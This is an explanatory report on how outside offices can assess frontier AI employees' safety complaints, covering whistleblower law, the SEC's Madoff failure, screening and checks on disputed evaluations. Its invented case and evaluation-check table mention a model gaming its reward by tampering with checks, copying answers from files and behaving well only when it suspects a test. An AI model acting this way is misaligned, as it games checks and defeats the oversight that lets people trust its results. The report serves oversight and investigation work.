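# Technical expertise needed to assess frontier AI employees' safety concerns

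## What an outside office has to decide about an AI employee's concern

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees sometimes come to believe that something at the company is unsafe, misreported or in breach of a rule or a public promise. They can report these concerns to several kinds of outside office, including regulators' reporting channels and state law officers. Some people have also proposed an ombudsperson, an independent official who looks into complaints. When the company disputes a concern, the office that receives it has to find out who is right, and much of what it needs to know is technical.

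In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer writes to an outside office with three complaints about one model. Before release, the company published a test of the model's skill at cyberattacks in which it solved 11 of 50 tasks, below the 20 at which the company has promised extra safeguards. The engineer writes that the model solved 27 when colleagues let it work longer on each task, and that the company left this out. She also objects that, after a colleague noticed midway through training that the model was earning reward for tampering with the checks on its work, managers let training continue for nine days before fixing the fault. Her third complaint is that a former contractor's account could still copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for six weeks after the contract ended. The company answers that the longer runs broke the rules of the test,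 that the nine days made no measurable difference to the model, and that nobody used the account.

The test in this story is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The model takes it inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and a set amount of computing. Evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, which is called elicitation. Every attempt leaves a transcript, a record of the model's actions and, where the company keeps it, its written reasoning. A training run is the long computation that produces the model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them toward outputs that score well. The promise of extra safeguards comes from the company's safety framework, its published commitments on which tests and safeguards apply at each level of capability.

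A lawyer can do a good deal with the engineer's letter. For instance, the framework may well bind the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, explains that California law makes such commitments binding on large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A general investigator can interview the colleagues, collect the emails and establish who knew about the 27 and when.

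Neither of them can tell from those records whether 27 is a better measure of the model than 11. The longer runs may have shown what a patient attacker would get out of it, or the model may have found the answers in a file that the harness had left open. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts and may have to run the test again. The training complaint depends on whether nine days of faulty reward changed how the model behaves, and nobody can determine that from a memo. To assess the contractor's account, someone has to know what the access logs would have recorded if anybody had copied the weights, and whether a competent intruder could have avoided leaving a trace.

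Some disputes between developers and their staff require much less technical expertise. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, the company said, had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that the three dispute this and believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Koch is hardly neutral, since he runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns. An employment lawyer with access to the messages and the company's rules could probably resolve most of this dispute, but not any technical concern the researchers might have raised about a model.

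### The 2024 request for an expert recipient

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to create a verifiably anonymous process for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

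In return, the signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate process of this kind before going public, once one existed. Until then, employees should keep the freedom to tell the public directly. When employees should go public therefore depends largely on what "adequate" and "relevant expertise" mean, and the letter doesn't define either term. The engineer would have little reason to wait if the organisation receiving her complaint could not tell 11 from 27.

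OpenAI's recent program for outside assessors does not meet the request. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to further employees, which helps an assessor looking for witnesses but not an employee who wants to stay unknown to the company.

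### Who can receive a concern in December 2026

The European Union has the only channel designed for this purpose that is already running. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened it in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes reports from anyone with a professional connection to such a provider, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* counts contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. Reports can be anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office put follow-up questions to a person whose name it does not know, which matters a great deal for technical concerns: the first thing an evaluation specialist would want to ask the engineer is which harness produced the 27. (The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is a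 separate form, and it requires a name and contact details.)

According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports. The AI Office has promised to acknowledge each report within seven days and to give an update on the results within three months, or six at most. People outside the EU may also use the channel, but a Californian engineer who did so would gain no EU protection against dismissal. For people whose contracts fall under EU law, that protection started in August 2026, on the timetable that Kodama and Chen set out. AIWI advised the AI Office on drafting the channel's policies but concedes that it cannot verify how the safeguards work in practice.

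In California, the legal basis for such reports is SB 53, a 2025 law on developers that have begun training at least one model with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Employees whose job is to assess or manage risk may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. The law names no specialist body. It protects these employees if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

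The engineer would do better to rely on a breach of the rules, since SB 53 requires a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to follow its published framework. She doesn't need to belong to a risk team, because an older provision, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of law to a government or law enforcement agency. Kodama and Chen's examples of what would count are misleading statements about catastrophic risk and departures from a published safety policy.

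New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53 apart from faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. The two laws may still name different recipients for employees' reports, so an office in New York should work from the text of the statute. Sayidali and colleagues single out the state's existing general whistleblower law as the broader exception among state laws, which mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct.

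U.S. federal protections for AI whistleblowers are still pending. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried unsuccessfully to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026 (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The bill would protect reports to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. AIWI notes that it would also cover reports to supervisors.

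Some of the concerns in the engineer's letter fit the Act better than others. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes two categories of concern that an employee could report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a weakness that could let outsiders steal the technology, and the contractor's account fits this well. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law or an inadequate response to a concrete and specific risk. The nine days of faulty training would qualify only if the engineer reasonably believed that they had created such a risk and that the managers had responded inadequately, so even her legal position would depend partly on a technical judgement.

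Two other proposals are before Congress. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, whose final text lawmakers were still negotiating in November. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would set federal safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors. By the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would displace only state laws less strict than its own, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that this Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in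 early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

No government appears to have created a dedicated ombudsperson for AI employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, recommends that any federal bill include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated government office. One reason is that reports would then reach the people best equipped to act on them. Another is that US law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover disclosures to a private organisation of the kind the 2024 signatories had in mind, or reports about a danger that breaks no law. Anyone setting up an office outside government needs legal advice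 on this before accepting disclosures.

Most recipients are on these lists because of their legal authority. Under the Grassley bill, a member of Congress with no technical staff is as valid a recipient as a regulator with a testing team. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide, therefore recommends that receiving agencies have, or have ready access to, technical AI expertise "sufficient to evaluate disclosures". How much expertise an agency needs depends on what it intends to do with a disclosure.

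### Five functions and three thresholds

An office can perform five functions, but few will perform all of them. The EU's AI Office comes close, since it advises, investigates, enforces and refers cases outside its remit to other bodies. The table shows how each function applies to the engineer's complaint.

| Function | What the office does | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Helps the engineer understand her options and whether her worry makes technical sense | A whistleblower lawyer, and a specialist who can answer questions in general terms |
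| Screening | Chooses which of her three claims to investigate | Someone with working experience of evaluations, training and security |
| Fact-finding | Obtains transcripts, training records and access logs, and checks both accounts against them | A specialist for each claim, with the computing to repeat a test |
| Deciding | Rules on whether the company misreported, acted unsafely or broke a commitment | Legal judgement, and enough technical command to weigh specialists who disagree |
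| Referring | Passes a claim, or a technical question drawn from it, to another body | Enough skill to word the question and to understand the answer |

Deciding on a concern generally takes more expertise than advising on one. Advising can still be difficult, because a worried employee may see only part of the work. AIWI observes that knowing whether "one should be concerned" is "not trivial in frontier AI". To help with this, it runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Such an expert can tell the engineer that a jump from 11 to 27 is worth reporting, but only someone with access to the company's records can confirm that it happened.

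An office does well to keep fact-finding separate from deciding, because the two are easily confused. It might find as fact that the 27 came from runs with ten times the usual budget, and then decide, with the lawyer again in the lead, whether the safety framework obliged the company to publish it. An office can also refer questions to specialists it does not employ, for example at a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, but it still has to protect its source. According to AIWI, the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, and a transcript that only four people opened may identify her as surely as her name would.

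Besides deciding what it is doing, the office has to decide how sure it needs to be, and three thresholds are relevant. The lowest is the reasonable belief that earns an employee legal protection, which Ganz and Koch describe as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. If the engineer saw the figure of 27 in a shared results file and had no sign of anything wrong with the runs, she very likely meets this threshold, and she stays protected even if the office later discovers that the model had cheated. A lawyer can apply this test with modest help, usually from one person who knows what an evaluation engineer would conclude from such a file.

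The office next has to decide whether the claim is plausible enough to investigate, which means asking whether it could be true and whether records exist that would show it. For example, it may need to know whether a longer budget can more than double a score on this type of test, or whether nine days of faulty reward would be enough to have a lasting effect on the model. People who have run evaluations and training can often answer such questions quickly. A general investigator would have to guess, and could drop a serious claim or spend months on a baseless one.

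The highest threshold is a finding that the claim is more likely true than not. To reach it, the office has to rule out the innocent explanations, which for the evaluation means reading transcripts for signs of cheating and perhaps repeating the runs under both budgets. Whistleblower statutes mainly address reasonable belief, so an office should write the two higher thresholds into its own rules unless its founding law supplies them. It should also say which question each one governs. Ganz and Koch recommend the same more-likely-than-not standard, known as preponderance of the evidence, for an employee who has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The outcome of that case would not establish whether she was right about the model.

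The engineer's three claims may well reach different levels of proof. Account records could establish within days that the contractor's access stayed open for six weeks, which is enough to find a lapse. It is harder to establish whether anyone copied the weights. If the logs for part of that period are missing, even an excellent security specialist may be unable to say that theft was more likely than not, and the office would have to uphold the complaint about the account while leaving the theft unproven.

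## Sorting concerns and turning them into questions that can be checked

An office that receives a letter like the engineer's has to choose which parts of it to investigate. Worried people tend to put what they saw, what they think it means and what they fear will follow into a single paragraph, and the office has to take that paragraph apart before it can check anything. It can do so in five steps:

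1. Separate claims of fact from technical judgements and predictions.
2. Write each claim as a question that has a possible answer.
3. Name the record or test that would answer the question.
4. Name the skill that someone needs to read the record or run the test.
5. Ask whether putting the question to the company would reveal the employee.

Suppose the engineer makes four claims in the part of the letter about the cyberattack test: that before release, colleagues ran the same 50 tasks with more time and the model solved 27; that the company's published report left that run out; that the 27 is a more accurate measure of the model than the 11; and that criminals will use the model to shut down hospitals within months of release.

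The longer run and its omission are claims of fact that a screener should be able to check against files. Whether 27 is the more accurate measure is a technical judgement, since two competent people could read the same files and disagree. The attack on hospitals is a prediction, and no record can confirm it today. The claim about the missing run doesn't depend on that prediction, though a screener who finds the hospital sentence overwrought may be tempted to discount the whole letter. It is better to look for a claim about the present that the prediction rests on, in this case that the released model can already carry out the main steps of such an attack.

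"Was the evaluation misleading?" can't be answered until somebody decides what would count as misleading. "Did any run before release solve 20 or more of the 50 tasks?" can be checked, and 20 is the score at which the company promised extra safeguards. It helps to write down in advance which answer would favour the engineer and which would favour the company. The answer to "Did colleagues run the test with more time?" would favour neither, because the company already agrees that they did and disputes only whether the rules allowed it. The company's reply therefore needs the same sorting as the letter, and the office needs to find out whether the rules contained a time limit when the run took place or whether someone added it after seeing the score.

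| Claim | Question | Record or test | Skill | Risk of revealing the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A longer run solved 27 tasks (fact) | Did any run before release solve 20 or more, and with how much time? | Results files and run settings | Has run evaluations | High if few people opened the file |
| The company left the run out (fact) | Does the published report mention any run besides the one that scored 11? | The published report | Careful reading | None |
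| The longer run broke the rules (fact, from the company) | Did the written rules contain a time limit on the day of the run? | Dated versions of the test plan | General investigator, with some help | Moderate |
| 27 is the truer measure (judgement) | Did the model solve the extra tasks honestly, and would a real attacker have that much time? | Transcripts, perhaps a repeat of the test | Has run cyber evaluations and read their transcripts | High if few people opened the file |
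| Criminals will attack hospitals (prediction) | Can the released model, with its safeguards on, carry out the main steps? | A new test of the released model | Cybersecurity specialist | None, if the office tests the public version |

The office can immediately read the published report and try out the released model without the company learning that anyone has complained. The transcripts take longer, because the office needs the company's cooperation to get them and a scarce specialist to interpret them.

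The skill column should describe something a person has done. "AI expert" is too vague, since someone who has spent ten years on image recognition may never have read the transcript of a cyber evaluation. If nobody in the office has the skill, the screener should record the gap and find someone who does. It would be a serious mistake to close the claim because nobody on staff can follow it.

The page for AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the advice service for insiders mentioned earlier, has a good test for the last step. AIWI tells insiders to imagine a knowledgeable member of their team reading the question, and to consider whether that colleague could work out who sent it. If only four people opened the results file, a request for "the run that scored 27" fails the test. A request for every run of the evaluation in the three months before release hides the engineer better, but gives the office more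 to read. Sometimes no wording is safe, and the office then has to ask her whether she wants it to continue.

### How the SEC handled the Madoff complaint

An agency can receive an excellent complaint and still ask the wrong questions about it. The best-documented example comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. For years its staff failed to see that Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) reconstructed how the staff had handled the warnings.

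According to beSpacific's extract from the summary, the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992. It conducted three examinations and two investigations, and the Inspector General judged none of them thorough and competent. He found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work.

The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, an independent fraud investigator with a background in derivatives trading who had never worked for Madoff. The SEC Office of Inspector General traced three versions of it, from May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 red flags and said it was "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff claimed to hold shares in large companies and to limit both losses and gains with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Markopolos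 argued that nobody could earn returns as steady as those Madoff reported that way.

Most of his letter was therefore technical judgement, but it raised a question of fact, which was whether Madoff had made the trades at all. The SEC could have answered this without Madoff's help, because American share trades settle through the Depository Trust Company, which would have had records of any real ones. *The Madoff Case*, an anonymous website that should be treated with some care, quotes a passage from the Inspector General's report in which an outside trading expert concludes that checking the trades with an independent party such as the Depository Trust Company would have exposed the scheme in 2006.

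In a passage reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *How the SEC Failed*, the Inspector General wrote that the relatively inexperienced enforcement staff "failed to appreciate the significance" of Markopolos's analysis. They instead spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether investors had received adequate disclosures. Securities lawyers know how to answer these questions, which is probably why the staff drifted towards them.

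Benefits Canada reports that a staff attorney recently out of law school did most of the work. She had been at the SEC for 19 months when she got the case, had never led an investigation, and had little exposure to the brokerage business. The investigators were also unfamiliar with options trading. A forum post, *Mr. Madoff and His Ponzi Fund*, quotes a memo from January 2006. If the memo is genuine, the staff recorded that the complaint contained no specific facts about the alleged scheme, although Markopolos's letter ran to 21 pages.

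One SEC staff member dismissed the man who had complained about Madoff as being "on a fishing expedition" and lacking the SEC's detailed understanding of Madoff's business, according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). Managers did not notice that staff had misunderstood the complaint. They gave the staff attorney the SEC's highest performance rating, partly for her ability to understand the case's complex issues, according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Cooley. An office without specialists may have nobody who can tell when its staff have misunderstood a complaint.

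The SEC's routine examiners had a similar weakness. Outside consultants found that the examiners had not understood how Madoff executed, cleared and settled his supposed trades, and had not obtained trading data from an independent source, according to the SEC's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations*. The Inspector General testified that examiners who caught Madoff in contradictions either disregarded them or simply asked him to explain, Courthouse News reported. An AI office would repeat this mistake if it asked a developer's managers whether the longer runs broke the rules and took their word for it.

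Missing expertise was only part of the problem. In *SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme*, two senior SEC officials, Khuzami and Walsh (2009), also acknowledged poor supervision, weak planning, leads that nobody followed up and too few resources. But *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* quotes Markopolos as arguing that a team of lawyers sent to look at derivatives will never find a fraud. The check with the Depository Trust Company suggests otherwise, since a lawyer could have requested those records. The SEC needed expertise mainly to recognize that it should request them.

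### What the SEC changed

After the Madoff fraud, the SEC reorganised its staff and its handling of tips. Khuzami and Walsh described five national units, each specialising in an area such as asset management or complex financial products, and a plan to hire people with market experience to help staff them. They also described a searchable database of staff's professional backgrounds and skills, so that an investigator with a question about options could find a colleague who had traded them. A new Office of Market Intelligence would sort incoming tips, and examiners would have to routinely verify assets and account information with third parties.

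Some of the SEC's more mundane changes may be the most useful for an AI office to copy. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended written guidance on evaluating complaints. The guidance would name the people to consult and require staff to record who decided to pursue or drop a complaint, and why. The SEC also built a central database of tips, which it began using in March 2011. Until then, according to Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff*, a regional office could not see whether another had received a similar complaint.

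The questions on the SEC's online form depend on the allegation, according to Hilder Law's *SEC Aims To Streamline Complaint Process*. An AI office could design its form the same way. Someone reporting a disputed evaluation would have to give the harness and time limit used for each score, and someone reporting a security lapse, the system and the dates. This would spare the office a round of follow-up questions, which can take weeks when the employee is anonymous and logs in only occasionally.

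It is unclear how much these changes improved the SEC's judgement. In February 2021 its Office of Inspector General issued another report on the subject, *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program*.

### Volume and screening errors

Screeners may also have little time for each tip. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and cites a 2023 estimate that only 30 to 50 people screened tips. Together, these figures imply about 500 to 830 tips per person per year, or two to three every working day. At that pace, nobody could properly assess a complaint like Markopolos's, whose team had spent several hundred hours working out the details.

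Only 47 whistleblowers received an award that year. The SEC pays awards only when a case ends in substantial penalties, often years after the tip, so a tip that earned no award that year may still have been useful.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff and money to process tips well, because companies have less reason to obey the rules if the office often penalises them over false tips, and employees stop reporting if it fails to act on true ones. In at least 40% of the cases Beri and Baker examined, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act.

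They say that a whistleblower programme has to attract tips and process them, but they "focus exclusively on the former problem". They couldn't have learned much about screening from their evidence anyway, because they drew their 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers and included only people whose tips eventually succeeded. The sample therefore has no examples of good complaints that an office permanently rejected.

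An AI office will probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC, because only a few companies train frontier models. It will have more time for each concern, but the concerns may be harder to judge. An invented example shows how much the screener's skill could matter. An office receives 200 concerns in a year, and a full investigation would uphold 20 of them. A generalist recognises 60% of those 20 and wrongly sends 30% of the other 180 for investigation. A specialist recognises 90% and wrongly sends 10%.

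| Who screens | Investigations opened | Serious concerns caught | Serious concerns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 66 | 12 | 8 |
| Specialist | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Generalist with a low bar, then specialist | about 28 | about 17 | about 3 |

The office where a generalist screens concerns opens 30 more investigations than the one where a specialist does, but misses four times as many serious concerns. More than four in five of its investigations find nothing serious. If each investigation takes ten days of a specialist's time, the office spends 540 days a year on concerns that it should have closed at screening, compared with 180 days when a specialist screens. An office that uses less specialist time for screening may therefore need more of it for investigations.

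The last row of the table shows a compromise for an office that can get a specialist only part-time. The generalist closes only the clearly hopeless concerns and passes on 95% of the serious ones and 60% of the rest. The specialist then reads 127 concerns instead of 200, and the office loses about one more serious concern than it would if the specialist read everything. These figures assume that the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to overlook badly written letters, for example, the result could be better or worse than the table shows.

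The results also depend on how common serious concerns are. If only 4 of the 200 were serious, even the specialist would open about 23 investigations to catch three or four of them. So a low share of investigations that find a serious concern is weak evidence of bad screening. To learn its error rates, an office would have to give a sample of the concerns it closed to a second specialist who hasn't seen the first decision, and count the disagreements.

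### Expert advice before a formal report

An employee could also get expert help before she reports anything. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) argues for a telephone line on which AI company staff could talk through a worry with volunteer experts. A caller might learn in half an hour that a practice is normal, or that it is alarming enough to report. Beri and Baker propose a similar advice body inside the whistleblower office, to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred.

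Less formal help has also been available. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety practices, offered to inform their staff and to connect potential whistleblowers with support. He called the service experimental and committed to only a month.

AIWI's Third Opinion is more developed. It launched in December 2024, when AIWI was still called OAISIS, and it works in writing. An insider submits a question through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. AIWI's staff help refine the question, usually on an anonymous call, and agree with the insider on which experts to approach. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI then passes answers and follow-up questions between the insider and the experts, which can take several weeks, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

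AIWI illustrates the process with an invented employee, Tom, whose company doesn't publish its evaluations. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him ask instead when a lab should or should not publish its evaluations, and what precedent the leading companies have set. Rewording the question is much like the second step of screening, except that the question has to stay general. The experts never learn what Tom's company did, so he has to apply their answers to his own case.

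If time allows, the experts can also take part in a Delphi round, according to *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement of the service. Each expert answers separately, sees the others' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. If the experts disagreed, the insider would learn that the matter is open to dispute, which she could not learn from a single volunteer on the telephone.

If the insider is still worried afterwards, AIWI can introduce her to legal support organisations and, where the law permits, bring in the same experts. The experts' help fills a gap because, according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, most whistleblower support groups have no AI specialists of their own.

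One objection to using volunteers is that their knowledge may be out of date. Companies keep much of their current practice secret, so someone who left a frontier developer two years ago may not know what is normal there now. The other objection is that volunteers may recognise the caller. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, and a volunteer who used to work at the company might know the caller's voice or guess the project from two details.

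Third Opinion deals with the second problem better than a telephone line could. The experts never speak to the insider, who can refuse to let anyone see her question unless she knows who they are. AIWI also excludes experts with meaningful ties to an organisation related to hers. It admits that it can't guarantee anonymity, and it warned when announcing the service that a court could force it to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted.

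To avoid relying on outdated knowledge, AIWI recruits experts separately for each question, often people already working on the topic, and lets the insider suggest names. This helps, but the people who know most about current practice work at the companies or have recently left, and they are also the most likely to recognise a colleague's question. Making the question vaguer protects the insider but makes the answer less useful.

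For many questions the loss is tolerable. An academic who has never worked at a frontier developer can explain why a longer time limit might raise a score from 11 to 27, and how to report both results honestly. The greater danger is that an adviser who doesn't know practice has changed will wrongly reassure an employee, who may then never contact an office. An adviser can reduce that danger by telling her when they last did this kind of work and which facts about her case would change their answer.

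## Checking a disputed evaluation result

The engineer's complaint about the cyberattack test concerns two scores, the published 11 and the disputed 27, which fall on either side of the company's threshold of 20. Before anyone can judge which score better measures the model, a specialist has to find out how each was produced. The table lists eight checks. It helps to do them in order because an early answer can settle the dispute. For example, if the two scores came from different versions of the model, there is little point in arguing about time limits.

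| Check | Record to ask for | Who can read it | What a misleading result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Run settings that identify the version, and the identifier of the released one | Someone who has run evaluations | The low score belongs to an earlier, weaker version |
| Harness, budget and elicitation | Harness code, prompts, tools, time and computing limits | Someone who has built or repaired a harness | The model fails because a tool is broken or its budget runs out |
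| Number of runs | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Someone trained in statistics | Chance could easily explain the difference |
| Scoring | Scoring code, instructions to graders, dated changes to either | Evaluation engineer, with a subject specialist for unclear answers | One score counts single attempts and the other the best of many |
| Leaked test items | Dates when tasks became public, and a search of the training data for them | Someone who has worked with training data | The model does far better on public tasks than on private ones |
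| Cheating | Complete transcripts | Someone who has read many transcripts of this kind of test | The model copied the answer from a file |
| Recognising the test | Transcripts with the model's unedited reasoning | The same person | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Published summary | Raw results, drafts of the report, emails about both | General investigator, with some help | The report leaves out a run or a caveat |

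### The model version, the harness and the budget

In spring 2026 people argued about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the argument to two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that shared a name. Some sceptics were relying on results from an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The checkpoint that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both sides had accurate numbers, but reconciling them required knowing which checkpoint each number described.

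The office should therefore confirm that the 11 and the 27 came from the same checkpoint, and that the company released that checkpoint and not a later one. This check is usually quick, since the checkpoint's identifier should be in each run's settings.

The harness takes longer to check, because a fault in it can look exactly like a lack of ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a paper on reading agents' transcripts, cites studies in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks. It also describes tests that count a task as failed when the model refuses to attempt it. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, but very weak evidence about what the model could do for a criminal who got round them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents on many tests, found a flaw in one of its own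 harnesses only when it analysed the transcripts after the evaluation.

The budget is likely to cause the most argument in the engineer's case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varies its budgets widely by purpose. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each short task it uses to track progress, a limit that AISI acknowledges understates what the models can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks and expects that models would do better still with more.

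A low limit is sensible for tracking progress because it keeps results comparable between models, but it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. If the company's framework promises safeguards once the model could help such an attacker, the company can't easily defend the 11 by pointing out that every earlier model had the same limit. But if the company chose its threshold of 20 with short runs in mind, it can fairly object to comparing the 27 with that threshold. The specialist needs to read how the company justified the threshold as well as how it ran the test.

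### Whether chance could explain the difference

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so two scores may differ by luck. AISI's tests of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints show how little a few attempts can establish. Both checkpoints attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. The later one finished 6 of 10.

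Fisher's exact test can check whether luck could produce this apparent doubling. The test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good and that nine of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever checkpoint made them. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 105,840 of them, the successes split five and four between the checkpoints, which is as even as possible. In the other 62,120, the split is at least as uneven as three and six. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, which is a two-sided p-value of 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

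These runs alone do not show whether the later checkpoint is better or the two are equal. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an evaluator needs about 40 runs of each checkpoint, or closer to 50 with Fisher's exact test, which is conservative.

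More runs are expensive, so the office should first ask for evidence that already exists. The later checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first never did. If the first also had ten attempts, as Epoch AI's account implies, a test that combines the two networks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is much more suggestive. Partial progress would help too, because "3 of 10" counts a run that stalls at step 31 and one that stalls at step 4 equally as failures. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores each run by how far it got.

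If the engineer's scores of 11 and 27 each came from one attempt at each of the 50 tasks, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. This assumes that there were only two runs to compare. If the company ran the longer test five times and scored 12, 9, 14, 10 and 27, the engineer may have seen the one odd result. The office therefore needs the complete log of runs, and it should ask why anyone abandoned or omitted a run.

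### Scoring rules and leaked answers

Evaluators differ in how they score repeated attempts. Epoch AI found that AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it scores 5% under AISI's method, but its chance of being counted as successful under OpenAI's is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Both methods are legitimate, but OpenAI's is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without being caught, and AISI's if a failed attempt would expose them.

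Many tests also use an AI model to grade answers. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends comparing such graders with human experts and recording a test's settings so that others can reproduce it. The office can ask the company for the comparison and the settings. If the company never compared its grader with a person, a cyber specialist can regrade a few dozen answers without seeing the original marks and count the disagreements.

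A model may also score well because it saw the test during training. The simplest check is to compare its scores on tasks that have been on the internet with its scores on tasks the evaluator kept private. METR (2026) tried this in March 2026 on its own tests, which measure a model's time horizon. This is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10% when METR left out the public tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven.

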